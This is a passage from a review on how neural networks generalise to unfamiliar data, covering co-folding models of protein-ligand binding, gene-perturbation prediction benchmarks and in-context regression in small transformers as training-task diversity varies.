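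The researchers also tested how well copying from the training data could predict binding. They took the most similar training complex and placed the new molecule so that the part it shared with that complex's molecule lay in the same position. On the more similar complexes, this was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3 when they judged only the molecule's position. The method can't be used in practice, because picking the most similar complex requires already knowing how the new molecule binds.

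More training data did not fix the problem. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, was trained on structures released up to June 2023, which added more than 25,000 entries. More of the test complexes resembled something in the training data, but Boltz-2 was not noticeably better than Boltz-1 on complexes with the same level of similarity to the training data. Widening the range of training data had the same limited effect for the curve $x^2$.

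Molecules that occur in many different proteins were an exception. The networks did better on unfamiliar complexes when the molecule resembled ones with at least 100 training examples, such as the helper molecules that many enzymes need. A likely reason is the variety of pockets in which these molecules appear in the training data, but they also have more examples, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. When Škrinjar and colleagues left these molecules out, success fell almost in a straight line as similarity decreased.

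They concluded that the networks largely memorise positions from their training data. The evidence that the networks depend strongly on similar examples is very good, but "memorise" may be slightly too strong. Even the least similar group has some successes, and a network that adapts a known position to a new molecule is doing more than recalling it.

### Binding sites that should no longer work

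In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) made unfamiliar complexes by altering familiar ones, rather than searching for them. They started with the protein CDK2 and ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids help to hold it in CDK2's binding pocket. They replaced all 11 amino acids that touch ATP, in three different ways, and ran AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom on the altered complexes. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

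| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | ATP bound in simulation | What the networks predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine, which is tiny and makes few contacts | 42% | ATP still in the pocket, in all four |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% | ATP entirely in the pocket in two, displaced but still close in the others |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | ATP still in the original pocket |

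The glycine result is not clearly a mistake, because ATP stayed bound for much of the simulation, but the other two results are clearly mistakes. Some of the predicted structures even had overlapping atoms.

CDK2 with ATP was in the networks' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a complex absent from it, the protein MEK1 with a drug-like molecule. Three of the four networks again kept the molecule close to its original position after every change. The researchers then altered all 285 complexes of CASF-2016 and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the molecules it had placed correctly before the changes stayed where they were. This error was common even at high confidence. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, 78% were correct for the unaltered proteins, and 42% to 52% still had the molecule in its original position after the pocket was destroyed.

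Changing the molecule had more varied effects. The researchers added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, each making it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. In simulation, the glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group, 6% with two and never with three. Chai-1 placed it outside the pocket after the first methyl group, which was too early, while Boltz-1 still placed it close to the original site after all of them had been added. AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually.

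Masters and colleagues suggest that the related sequences are the cause. Most of the altered protein's sequence is unchanged, so a search with it probably finds the same relatives as before, and much of the network's input stays the same. They did not test this by removing those sequences. The training data may also contribute. They contain structures of molecules that did bind, and seldom include a protein with a ruined pocket and the rest intact, so a network can learn to rely on the whole protein instead of the pocket.

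The same tendency causes errors on natural proteins, not just on a protein with 11 ruined amino acids, for which nobody designs drugs. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, Walters describes a test of Boltz-1 on molecules that bind away from a protein's main pocket. Most of its predictions were more than 10 Å off, often because co-folding networks put such molecules in the main pocket.

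### Where the networks are still useful

Dependence on similar examples is less of a problem for the many drug projects that involve well-studied proteins. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* reports that several co-folding entries placed more than 80% of molecules correctly in a blind antiviral challenge that included the coronavirus main protease. A simple method based on the known positions of related molecules reached about 70%, which means much of that success did not require a network.

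*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 on 557 new complexes of another coronavirus protein, Mac1. The networks were better than docking software at predicting the molecules' positions, but worse at telling molecules that bind from those that don't. All the complexes had the same protein, so the study tested generalisation to new molecules but not to new proteins.

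Users also need to know which predictions to trust. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) compared 25 predictions per complex from each of seven co-folding models. When only some of the 25 were right, picking the one with the highest confidence succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for picking at random. Agreement among the predictions was more informative. They differed from each other by an average of 0.30 Å when all 25 were right and 3.11 Å when all were wrong. A score based on agreement separated right from wrong top predictions with an AUC of 0.866, compared with 0.757 for confidence. As with the river-flow networks, though, agreement can't reveal an error that all the runs share, such as always choosing the familiar pocket.

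### Closed models and new data

The largest reported gain on unfamiliar complexes comes from a closed model. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced in February that its system IsoDDE had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least similar group of Runs N' Poses. The trade article *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* reports accuracies of 50% for IsoDDE and 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. IsoDDE also predicted binding strength slightly better than physics-based calculations that start from measured structures. On one benchmark, its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with measured values, compared with 0.78 for the calculations.

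This is strong evidence that neural networks can do much better on unfamiliar complexes. We cannot tell how much of the improvement came from data, because the company has not disclosed its method. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the company's director of machine learning describes a mixture of public, synthetic and licensed data. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals points out that nobody outside the company knows how much private structures contributed. Runs N' Poses measures similarity only to public structures, so it would miss a near-copy in a private collection. Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his team is making gains with public data.

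*Pearl* (2025), a closed model from the company Genesis, was trained on large amounts of synthetic data. It succeeded on 85.2% of Runs N' Poses, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3, when scored on the best of several predictions. Three quarters of the molecules in the benchmark have a similarity above 50, so the overall score is a weak measure of performance on unfamiliar ones. Walters notes in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* that Genesis had not disclosed the source or contents of the synthetic data.

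Models that outside researchers can run have improved slowly on the least similar complexes. On these, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) reports success rates of 28.9% for AlphaFold 3, 27.8% for the newer ESMFold2 and 21.1% for Protenix. Combining the internal representations of several models raised Protenix to 25.6% and ESMFold2 to 28.9%, which only matches AlphaFold 3.

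Predicted structures can also be used as extra data to train models that predict binding strength. Hsu, Grevtsev and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI-Predicted Complexes Teach Machine Learning to Compute Drug Binding Affinity?* that the benefit depends heavily on the structures' accuracy. Co-folding models are least accurate on unfamiliar complexes, so this approach is likely to help least with those complexes, even though they are where new data are most needed.

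New measurements avoid that difficulty. Škrinjar and colleagues recommend pooling the structures that drug companies hold privately, and point to the OpenBind consortium, which plans large-scale measurements of protein–molecule structures for chosen targets. Such data could still help despite the disappointing result for Boltz-2, because Boltz-2's extra structures were whatever researchers happened to publish in those two years and were not selected for variety.

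## Predicting the effect of gene changes never tested

Geneticists can collect training data more systematically than drug researchers usually do, by changing thousands of genes one at a time and recording how cells respond. They want networks to learn from these experiments to predict the effects of changes that nobody has tested. Experiments will never cover every possible change, because the roughly 20,000 human genes form about 200 million pairs, and the same change can affect different kinds of cell differently.

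### Many measurements of few gene changes

A cell copies its active genes into RNA, so the amount of RNA from a gene shows how active it is. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn a gene up, down or off in a cell, and measure the RNA from thousands of genes in that cell. They do this for many cells at once, changing different genes in different cells, and read from each cell which gene they changed.

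Earlier Perturb-seq experiments had covered a few hundred gene changes at most. In *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) turned down 9,866 genes in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. They also ran a screen in RPE1, a line of retinal cells, and collected data from more than 2.5 million cells in total. They called the result "information-rich" because each cell gives thousands of measurements, whereas older screens often recorded only something simple, such as growth.

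Data for predicting the effects of untested gene changes contain far fewer distinct examples than cells, because all the cells with the same gene turned down are repeats of one example. Extra cells make the measured response more precise but add no new gene changes. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reports that *GEARS*, a network built for this task, was trained on two screens with more than 170,000 cells each but only 1,092 and 1,543 gene changes.

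Only 31% of the gene changes in K562 had a detectable effect on overall gene activity. Two cell lines are also few examples from which to learn how a response depends on cell type. When Replogle and colleagues turned down the same gene in K562 and RPE1, the two responses had a typical correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.50 between two K562 screens that ran for six and eight days. Some of the disagreement between the cell lines is therefore noise, but probably not all of it.

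### Seven networks against simple arithmetic

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested GEARS, another network called CPA, and five foundation models: scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. The foundation models had first been trained on cell atlases, which record gene activity in millions of unaltered cells. Only scGPT and scFoundation were claimed to predict the effects of gene changes, so the researchers adapted the other three.

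The first test, on pairs of genes, used data from an earlier experiment in K562 cells that increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. Those pairs were only 2.5% of the 4,950 that 100 genes can form. The researchers trained the networks on all 100 single changes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the other half. They repeated this with five random splits.

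One baseline predicts no change at all. The other, called the additive baseline, adds up the effects of the two single changes:

$$\hat y_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

Here $y_0$ is a gene's activity in unaltered cells, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are its activity when the researchers turn up only gene A or only gene B. All the values are logarithms. In an invented example using base 2, suppose a gene's activity is 3 in unaltered cells (8 copies of RNA), 4 with A turned up (16 copies) and 5 with B turned up (32 copies). A doubles the activity and B quadruples it, so the additive baseline predicts that together they multiply it by eight, giving 4 + 5 − 3 = 6, or 64 copies.

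All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, although the baseline uses no data on pairs. The researchers mainly measured error as the distance between predicted and actual activity over the 1,000 most active genes. The overall result was the same when they used the genes whose activity changed most, or measured the correlation between predicted and actual changes.

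Beating the additive baseline requires predicting interactions, where the effect of changing two genes together differs from the sum of their separate effects. If the gene in the example reaches 5 instead of 6, the interaction is buffering, and if it reaches 7, it is synergistic. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 measurements, about 4%. No network detected them better than the no-change baseline. That baseline can detect interactions by accident, because it predicts 3, far below the additive value of 6, which counts as predicting buffering. Buffering was about four times as common as synergy, and the networks mostly predicted buffering too.

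For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT made the same prediction whichever genes the experimenters had changed. The predictions of GEARS and scFoundation varied, but considerably less than the real responses did.

The second test was on single genes absent from the training data, in K562 and RPE1. Here the simplest baseline predicts the average response to all the gene changes in training. A slightly more complicated one is a linear model, which predicts the activity of gene $i$ after a change to gene $j$ as

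$$\hat y_{ij} = b_i + g_i^{\top} W p_j$$

where $b_i$ is the average activity of gene $i$ in training, $g_i$ and $p_j$ are short lists of numbers that describe the measured gene and the changed gene, and $W$ is a table of weights fitted to the data. None of the networks tested consistently beat either baseline.

The researchers also used the linear model to test what pretraining had contributed, by giving it lists of numbers from other sources. With lists from scGPT or scFoundation, it beat the average response but did not consistently beat the same model using lists computed from the training data alone. Pretraining on atlases therefore helped only a little. With lists computed from gene changes in a different cell line, the linear model consistently beat every other method.

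The last result is good evidence that data on gene changes are more useful than data on unaltered cells, but it came from an easier task. The researchers could describe a test gene in this way only if an experiment had already changed that gene in the other cell line. The model therefore had data on both the gene and the cell line and lacked only the combination, like the networks that had to recognise a familiar car from a familiar angle.

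Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the networks' developers to check the code used to run the networks, so coding mistakes are unlikely to explain the poor results. But they used only four data sets, three of them from K562 cells, so the networks might do better in other cells.

### Whether the scores hide real skill

Some researchers replied that the scores understated what the networks had learned. Suppose a gene change moves 10 of 1,000 measured genes 1 unit away from their average and leaves the rest at theirs. Predicting the average for every gene gives a mean squared error of 10/1,000 = 0.01. A second prediction includes all ten effects but is off by 0.15 on every gene because of noise. Its mean squared error is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, more than twice as large, even though only the second prediction contains information about this gene change.

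In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in real data. They split the cells with each gene change in half and used one half to predict the other, which is about as good as repeating the experiment. In the K562 data of Replogle and colleagues, this gave a higher mean squared error than predicting the average response, so mean squared error can't be a good test of a network on these data.

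Correlation has a different weakness. Researchers usually correlate the predicted and actual differences from unaltered control cells. If all the altered cells differ from the controls in much the same way, whichever gene was changed, a model can score well by predicting the average response every time. Measuring the differences from the average of the altered cells instead removes this advantage.

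Mejia and colleagues proposed a weighted error,

$$\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - \hat y_i)^2$$

in which the weights add up to 1 and are largest for the genes that respond to this gene change differently from how they respond to the others. They also retrained GEARS to minimise it. On pairs of genes, its median score on a related measure rose from −0.068 to 0.555, where 1 is perfect and the average response scores at most 0. The training data were the same, so the objective had caused much of the failure. As with the forecasts of record heat, minimising the ordinary squared error had favoured predictions close to the average.

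The gain was smaller on the harder task of predicting the effect of changing single genes absent from training. The retrained GEARS beat the average response on this task when tested only on the 5% of gene changes that affected the most genes. *Needles in the Haystack*, a later paper on the same problem, reports that weighted training also improved several other families of models.

The most direct reply to the negative results is *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, which compared 13 measures on 14 data sets and kept those that clearly separate a good prediction from an uninformative one. On these measures, the networks beat the average response, the no-change prediction and the linear model, and in some cases the additive baseline.

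This explains why the average response did so well, but it is a less convincing explanation of the results for pairs of genes. The additive baseline makes a different prediction for each pair, so a score that favours the average does not help it. Mejia and colleagues did not include this baseline in their comparison.

The weights in the new measures depend on which genes responded, so these measures only lightly penalise a network that predicts too many changes. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, make a similar objection to scoring only the most affected genes, because such a test has no negative examples. They list a drawback for every measure in use and suggest also predicting outcomes other than gene activity, such as how fast cells multiply. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the dispute as unresolved and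 recommends choosing a measure to suit the intended use.

### Unseen genes and unseen cells

"Untested" can mean that nobody has changed the gene in any cell, or only that nobody has done so in this kind of cell. The Virtual Cell Challenge, an annual competition run by the Arc Institute in California, moved from one kind of test towards the other between 2025 and 2026. The table lists the training data available for each test.

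| Test | The same gene, changed in other cells | Other genes, changed in the same cells |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on one screen | No | Yes |
| Linear model with data from a second cell line | Yes | Yes |
| 2025 Challenge | Yes for many genes, in public data | Yes |
| 2026 Challenge | Yes for nearly all genes, in public data | No |

A test on unseen genes measures whether a network can work out what a gene does from its relation to other genes, while a test on unseen cells measures whether it can adjust a known response to cells that start in a different state. A network could do fairly well on the second test by copying the response from another cell line, so its predictions need to be better than that copy. The unseen cells may also be more like the training cells than they appear. *VCBench* (2026), a benchmark with separate tests for genes and cells, therefore measures how closely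 each unseen cell line resembles the training ones before any gene is changed.

For the 2025 competition, Arc reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells. Teams received the results for 150 of them as training data, with 50 for practice and 100 for the final test, as BiopharmaTrend reports. The score combined the average error, how accurately teams predicted which genes' activity would change, and how well their predictions for different gene changes could be told apart.

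Almost every model had a larger average error than the baseline, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. The competition did not penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two parts of the score. One of those parts was flawed because enlarging all the predicted changes improved the score, and the third-placed team did this. The winners, from the company BioMap, had found that networks alone did not consistently beat statistical baselines, and they combined a network with simple statistics such as how often each gene had responded in training.

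### More cells and more kinds of cell

Newer models train on far more data about altered cells. Arc's State used more than 100 million of them from 70 cell lines, as well as nearly 170 million unaltered cells. It was 50% better than earlier methods at distinguishing the effects of different changes and twice as accurate at identifying the genes that respond, according to Myllia Biotechnology's *A Landmark STATE Model Publication in Cell*. (Myllia sells data of this kind.)

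Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* describes a model trained on 564 million cell states. The model predicts only how a response differs from the average one, so repeating the average gets no credit. It captures nearly 50% more signal than a simple average. The model also predicts responses to drugs and immune signals, so that figure may not hold for untested genes in particular.

The 2026 Challenge tested whether such progress carries over to new kinds of cell. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams received a list of genes to turn down and data on gene activity in unaltered cells from six cell lines, three for practice and three for the final test. They received no training set but could train on any other data they had. The score now combined six measures.

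The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.440. The next six teams scored between 0.315 and 0.335, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). Public data already included measurements for 277 of the 300 test genes in K562 and 298 in two other cell lines. The leading teams whose methods are known started from such measurements and adjusted them to the new cells. Even the third-placed team, from the company Xaira, combined its foundation model's predictions with measured responses.

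Illumina had its own Billion Cell Atlas, which covers gene changes in more than 200 cell lines. Illumina's large lead suggests that a wide range of cells helps, but it also used a different statistical method, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from the data. Two independent researchers came second without using a foundation model. They had carefully combined 222 data sets from 128 published studies, covering 86 kinds of cell or growing conditions.

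Arc analysed the ten best models in the practice round and found that their predictions differed too little between cell lines. For the same gene change, the predicted responses in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured responses had a similarity of only 0.55. Random measurement error may account for part of the gap, since it makes real responses look less alike. But David Burke, one of Arc's advisers, concluded that current models add little to what a measurement in another cell line already shows.

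The models also predicted effects on too many genes. In the practice cells, a typical gene change significantly affected 22 to 44 other genes. Illumina's model typically predicted about 500, and Xaira's 122 to 136. Illumina still won, so the six measures evidently did not penalise false positives heavily. Scores were lower on U-87MG, a brain tumour cell line in which a typical gene change affected 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two test lines.

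Arc is now working with Tahoe Therapeutics and the research organisation Biohub on a data set of more than 120 million cells. Tahoe Therapeutics says the new data set will contain over four times as many different perturbations (deliberate changes to cells, here with drugs) as its earlier data set, Tahoe-100M, though the number of cells will grow much less. Drug responses may not help much in predicting the effects of untested gene changes, however, because a drug can act on several genes at once.

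## Small transformers trained on few or many regression tasks

Biologists cannot easily tell how much variety a new kind of cell adds to a training set. Researchers who generate their own training data can set its variety exactly, and several groups have done this with small transformers.

A transformer reads a sequence of items, such as words or numbers, and predicts the next one. Each layer combines information from the earlier items, using some more than others. Large language models are transformers, and they can often do a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt (the text a user gives them). For example, a model that reads "2 gives 6, 5 gives 15, 4 gives" may continue with 12. Researchers call this in-context learning. The network's weights do not change while it reads the prompt, so its method for working out the rule must come from training. The experiments below test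 whether that method works for rules that were not in the training data.

### Two strategies for a hidden rule

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear rules. Each rule is a list of eight numbers, $w$, which turns an input $x$ of eight numbers into an answer

$$y = w \cdot x + \varepsilon$$

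where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a variance of 0.25. Before training, the researchers drew a pool of rules at random. Each training sequence used one rule from the pool and had 16 example pairs with new inputs and noise. The network had to predict each answer from the pairs before it. The researchers varied the size of the pool, up to about a million rules, but in the main comparison every network trained on 128 million sequences. They therefore changed the variety of the data while holding the volume fixed.

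For a rule from the pool, the best strategy is to check how well each rule in the pool fits the examples so far, and average the rules accordingly:

$$\hat w = \sum_i p_i\,w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

The weights $p_i$ add up to 1, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $j$ runs over the examples. A rule that fits the examples badly gets almost no weight. We call this strategy the pool average.

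For a new random rule, the best strategy is ridge regression, which doesn't use the pool at all:

$$\hat w = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

Each row of $X$ is the input of one example, $y$ lists the answers and $I$ is the identity matrix. Without the term $\sigma^2 I$, this would be ordinary least squares, which picks the rule that fits the examples most closely. The extra term pulls the estimate towards zero, which helps when the examples are few and noisy.

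Suppose the input is a single number, so each rule is a slope, and the pool has two rules, with slopes of 0 and 2. The table shows what each strategy estimates when every input is 1 and the noise is zero.

| Examples in the prompt | True slope 2 (in the pool): pool average | True slope 2: ridge regression | True slope 1.2 (new): pool average | True slope 1.2: ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
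| 1 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 1.18 |

When the true slope is 2, the pool average is almost exactly right after one example, while ridge regression needs many more to get close. But if the true slope is 1.2, extra examples make the pool average worse, because a slope of 2 fits them slightly better than a slope of 0 and gets more of the weight as examples accumulate.

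### The pool size at which the strategy changes

When trained on pools of up to about 64 rules, the networks of Raventós and colleagues had almost the same errors as the pool average. They were very accurate on new sequences from the pool's rules but poor on new rules, so an in-distribution test would not have revealed the problem. The networks had not overfitted in the usual sense, because every training sequence had new inputs and noise.

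As the pool of rules grew, the networks' predictions became more like those of ridge regression. To locate this change, the researchers trained the networks on two or four times as many sequences from the same pool. With fewer than about 16,000 rules, the extra training moved the networks away from ridge regression and made them worse on new rules, but with more than about 33,000 it helped by moving them closer to ridge regression.

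Surprisingly, the networks switched from the pool average to ridge regression at this point, even though the pool average still had a lower training loss. They did well on new rules only because they had not fully minimised their training loss. In the million photographs of cows and camels, by contrast, the animal rule and the background rule fitted the data equally well.

Even with about 33,000 rules in the pool, the pool average was much worse than ridge regression on new rules, so the pool was not dense enough to make the two strategies equivalent. The network was about as good as ridge regression on new rules, even those halfway between two rules from the pool. The networks also beat a blurred version of the pool average, in which each rule stands for a small region around it, so an imprecise memory of the pool is not enough to explain their success.

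The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from about 16,000 rules for 8 inputs to about 65,000 for 32. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of rules needed to densely cover all the possibilities, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The network and the training method also affected the threshold. A smaller network changed strategy at only 2,000 to 4,000 rules, and adding layers or widening it raised its threshold. Widening the larger network made no difference. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate.

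### Whether longer training undoes the change

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In their model, a network's predictions are a mixture of the two strategies, and the balance between them is

$$\log\frac{\text{weight on the pool average}}{\text{weight on the general strategy}} = \gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

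where $N$ is the number of training steps and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the training loss of the pool average is. $\Delta C$ measures how much more complex the pool average is, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data needed to carry out each strategy. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, and a third one inside $\Delta C$, come from fitting the model to trained networks.

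A larger pool makes the pool average more complex, since it has more rules to store, and reduces its advantage in training loss. Both effects favour the general strategy, which for linear rules is ridge regression. Longer training gives more weight to the advantage in training loss and so favours the pool average. With three fitted constants, the model closely predicted the networks' outputs on three kinds of task. The model also fits the finding that larger networks need more variety, because the fitted penalty for complexity was smaller in wider networks.

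The model implies that a network may learn the general strategy first and lose it later. Raventós and colleagues saw this below their threshold but not above it, even when they trained small networks for two million steps. Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with them about what happens above it. In a simpler task, where the network sees coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour, they found a slow drift towards the pool average even when there were many urns.

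Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived when this loss should happen in essentially the same task, with words in place of balls. Each document has $T$ words, all drawn at random from one of $D$ topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for the $K$ words in the vocabulary. The general strategy is to count. After $t$ words, it gives a word that has appeared $c$ times the probability

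$$\frac{c+1}{t+K}$$

With a vocabulary of 32 words, a word that appears 3 times in the first 16 gets a probability of 4/48, or about 8%. The amount of text a network needs to learn to count does not depend on the number of topics. To learn the topics themselves, a network must estimate about $D \times K$ probabilities, and networks begin to learn them once the training text has more words than that. With 512 topics and 32 words, this is about 16,000 words, or 128 documents of 128 words each.

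More topics therefore delay the loss but do not prevent it. One-layer transformers closely followed these predictions, with error on new topics falling and then rising at the predicted amounts of text. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the loss is inevitable as the training text grows, unless something limits the network's size or its training.

Other work supports a lasting threshold. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) found that a simplified, mathematically solvable transformer switches sharply from memorising its training tasks to solving new ones. However, Cagnetta and Christensen point out that this model cannot represent the pool average exactly, so it could not have shown a later return to that average. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds that test error rises during training when there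 are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports experiments on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. The time a network took to memorise its training tasks grew so steeply with the number of tasks that, by extrapolation, it would become infinite at about 7,000. This limit may reflect how much a network of that size can store. If so, it does not contradict Cagnetta and Christensen, who allow for such limits. The threshold can therefore depend on the size of the network, and perhaps on how long it trains, as well as on the data.

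### Many rules or widely spread rules

Raventós and colleagues drew their new rules from the same distribution as the pool, so a large pool included rules of every kind. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead left a whole region of rules out of training. Each rule was a list of ten numbers whose squares add up to 1, which makes it a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The training rules all came from a cap, the part of the surface within a certain angle of a fixed point. On a globe, a cap of 90° around the North Pole is the northern hemisphere, and a cap of 120° reaches to 30° south. In the main experiment, every training sequence had a new rule from the cap, so the number of rules was practically unlimited.

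Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well on new rules inside the cap but worse outside it. Networks trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including almost directly opposite the centre of the cap. When the researchers added noise to the answers, the transition moved from about 120° to about 135°.

As in the earlier experiment, the networks that generalised had not learned the best solution for the training data. An ideal strategy for rules from the cap only gives estimates inside it, so the best it can do for a rule on the far side is pick the nearest point in the cap. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more beat that strategy on the far side, though they were still far from accurate there until the cap reached about 120°.

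The transition came at about the same angle in networks with two, three and ten layers, and the number of dimensions made little difference either. A cap of 120° covers 75% of a sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, so the transition seems to depend on the angle rather than on the share of possible rules in the training data. With 94% covered, the networks in the main experiment had to generalise to only a small share of the possible rules, although these were the least like the training rules.

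In a further experiment, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks with caps of different sizes and between 4 and 2,048 rules. The results fell into three groups:

| Training rules | Rules the networks could solve |
|---|---|
| Few, in a cap of any size | Only the training rules |
| Many, in a small cap | New rules inside the cap |
| Many, in a large cap | New rules anywhere on the sphere |

Training on more rules from a small cap did not make up for the missing region, and a large cap helped little when training used only a few rules from it. The spread of the training data mattered less for the river-flow networks, which only had to forecast familiar rivers.

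Some of these networks solved rules anywhere on the sphere after training on at most 2,048 rules, far fewer than the 16,000 or more in the earlier experiment. But the two experiments used different criteria. Raventós and colleagues looked for the pool size above which extra training stops doing harm, while Goddard and colleagues looked for low error after a fixed, much shorter training run of about 7 million sequences.

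Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer a theory of which missing rules a network can solve. Suppose some training rules use only rainfall and the rest use only temperature. Kwon and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer trained on such a mixture can also solve rules that use both, given enough examples in the prompt, although no training rule combined them. If the new rules also use wind, which no training rule did, the expected squared error is

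$$q\,\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

where $q$ is the number of independent directions that the training rules cover (two in this example), $\theta$ is the angle between the new rules and those directions, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise. The error remains however many examples the prompt contains. Experiments with a standard small transformer agreed with both results. The network can thus recombine familiar parts, as the image networks did with cars and angles, but cannot supply a missing one.

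However, this theory does not explain the transition at 120°. Even a small cap contains rules that together cover all ten directions, but the networks trained on small caps still failed outside them. The proof assumes very long prompts and a simplified network, so it may miss difficulties that arise with 50 examples, the number Goddard and colleagues used.

Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions in a classification task and in two versions of a task with non-linear rules, at angles between about 60° and 135°, so the 120° value is specific to one kind of task. They also list changes that transformers failed to handle in other studies, such as inputs from a different distribution or a new kind of relation between inputs and answers. They suspect that the study that changed the input distribution did not vary the inputs enough in training. When they widened the range of inputs in their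 own experiments, they found a transition, but it was less clear.

### Programs close to the training set

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, tested a harder version of the same problem, in which the network has to write down the hidden rule. They generated about 7 million short arithmetic programs, each using one input, $x$, and up to six operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. The network was given 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a program that reproduced them all.

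The researchers measured the distance between two programs both by their code and by the shape of their output curves. They built three training sets of a million programs each. One spread the programs evenly over kinds of code, and another over kinds of behaviour. The third, which they called diverse, sampled evenly from the distinct functions the programs compute. The table gives the share of problems the networks solved in a single attempt.

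| Training set | Diverse test | Behaviour test | Code test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Spread over code | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

The network trained on the diverse set did about equally well on all three tests. The one trained for varied behaviour scored highest on its own test and lowest on the other two, so it was the most brittle.

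Voigt and colleagues attribute the steady results to better coverage of the possible programs. But their plots show the diverse set concentrated around the most common kinds of program, while the other two sets extend to rarer ones, which complicates this explanation. "Diverse" here means balanced between code and behaviour, not spread as widely as possible.

When the test set was of a different kind from the training set, the problems the networks solved were on average closer to the nearest training program than the ones they failed. On the diverse test set, where almost every problem was close to a training program, this distance hardly differed between solved and failed problems. The results for drugs and proteins followed the same pattern. Program length does not seem to explain this pattern, since the networks solved about the same share of problems at every length. But this is a correlation,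 and the distant programs could be harder for some other reason.

In a separate experiment on extrapolation, the researchers trained networks on the central 80% of programs and tested them on the outer 20%. When the researchers defined the centre by the programs' behaviour, the networks solved 13.1% of problems both inside and outside it. When the researchers defined it by code, the networks solved 18.8% inside and 13.0% outside, a relative drop of about 30%. The networks could produce unfamiliar curves from familiar pieces of code, but had more trouble with unfamiliar arrangements of code. Larger networks did better both inside and outside the centre, but the gap did not close.

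### Large language models

None of these studies gives a threshold for a large language model. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks or count them. They found that the threshold rises with a network's size, at least up to a point, which suggests that large models could need more variety. However, the text used to train large models also contains far more kinds of task.

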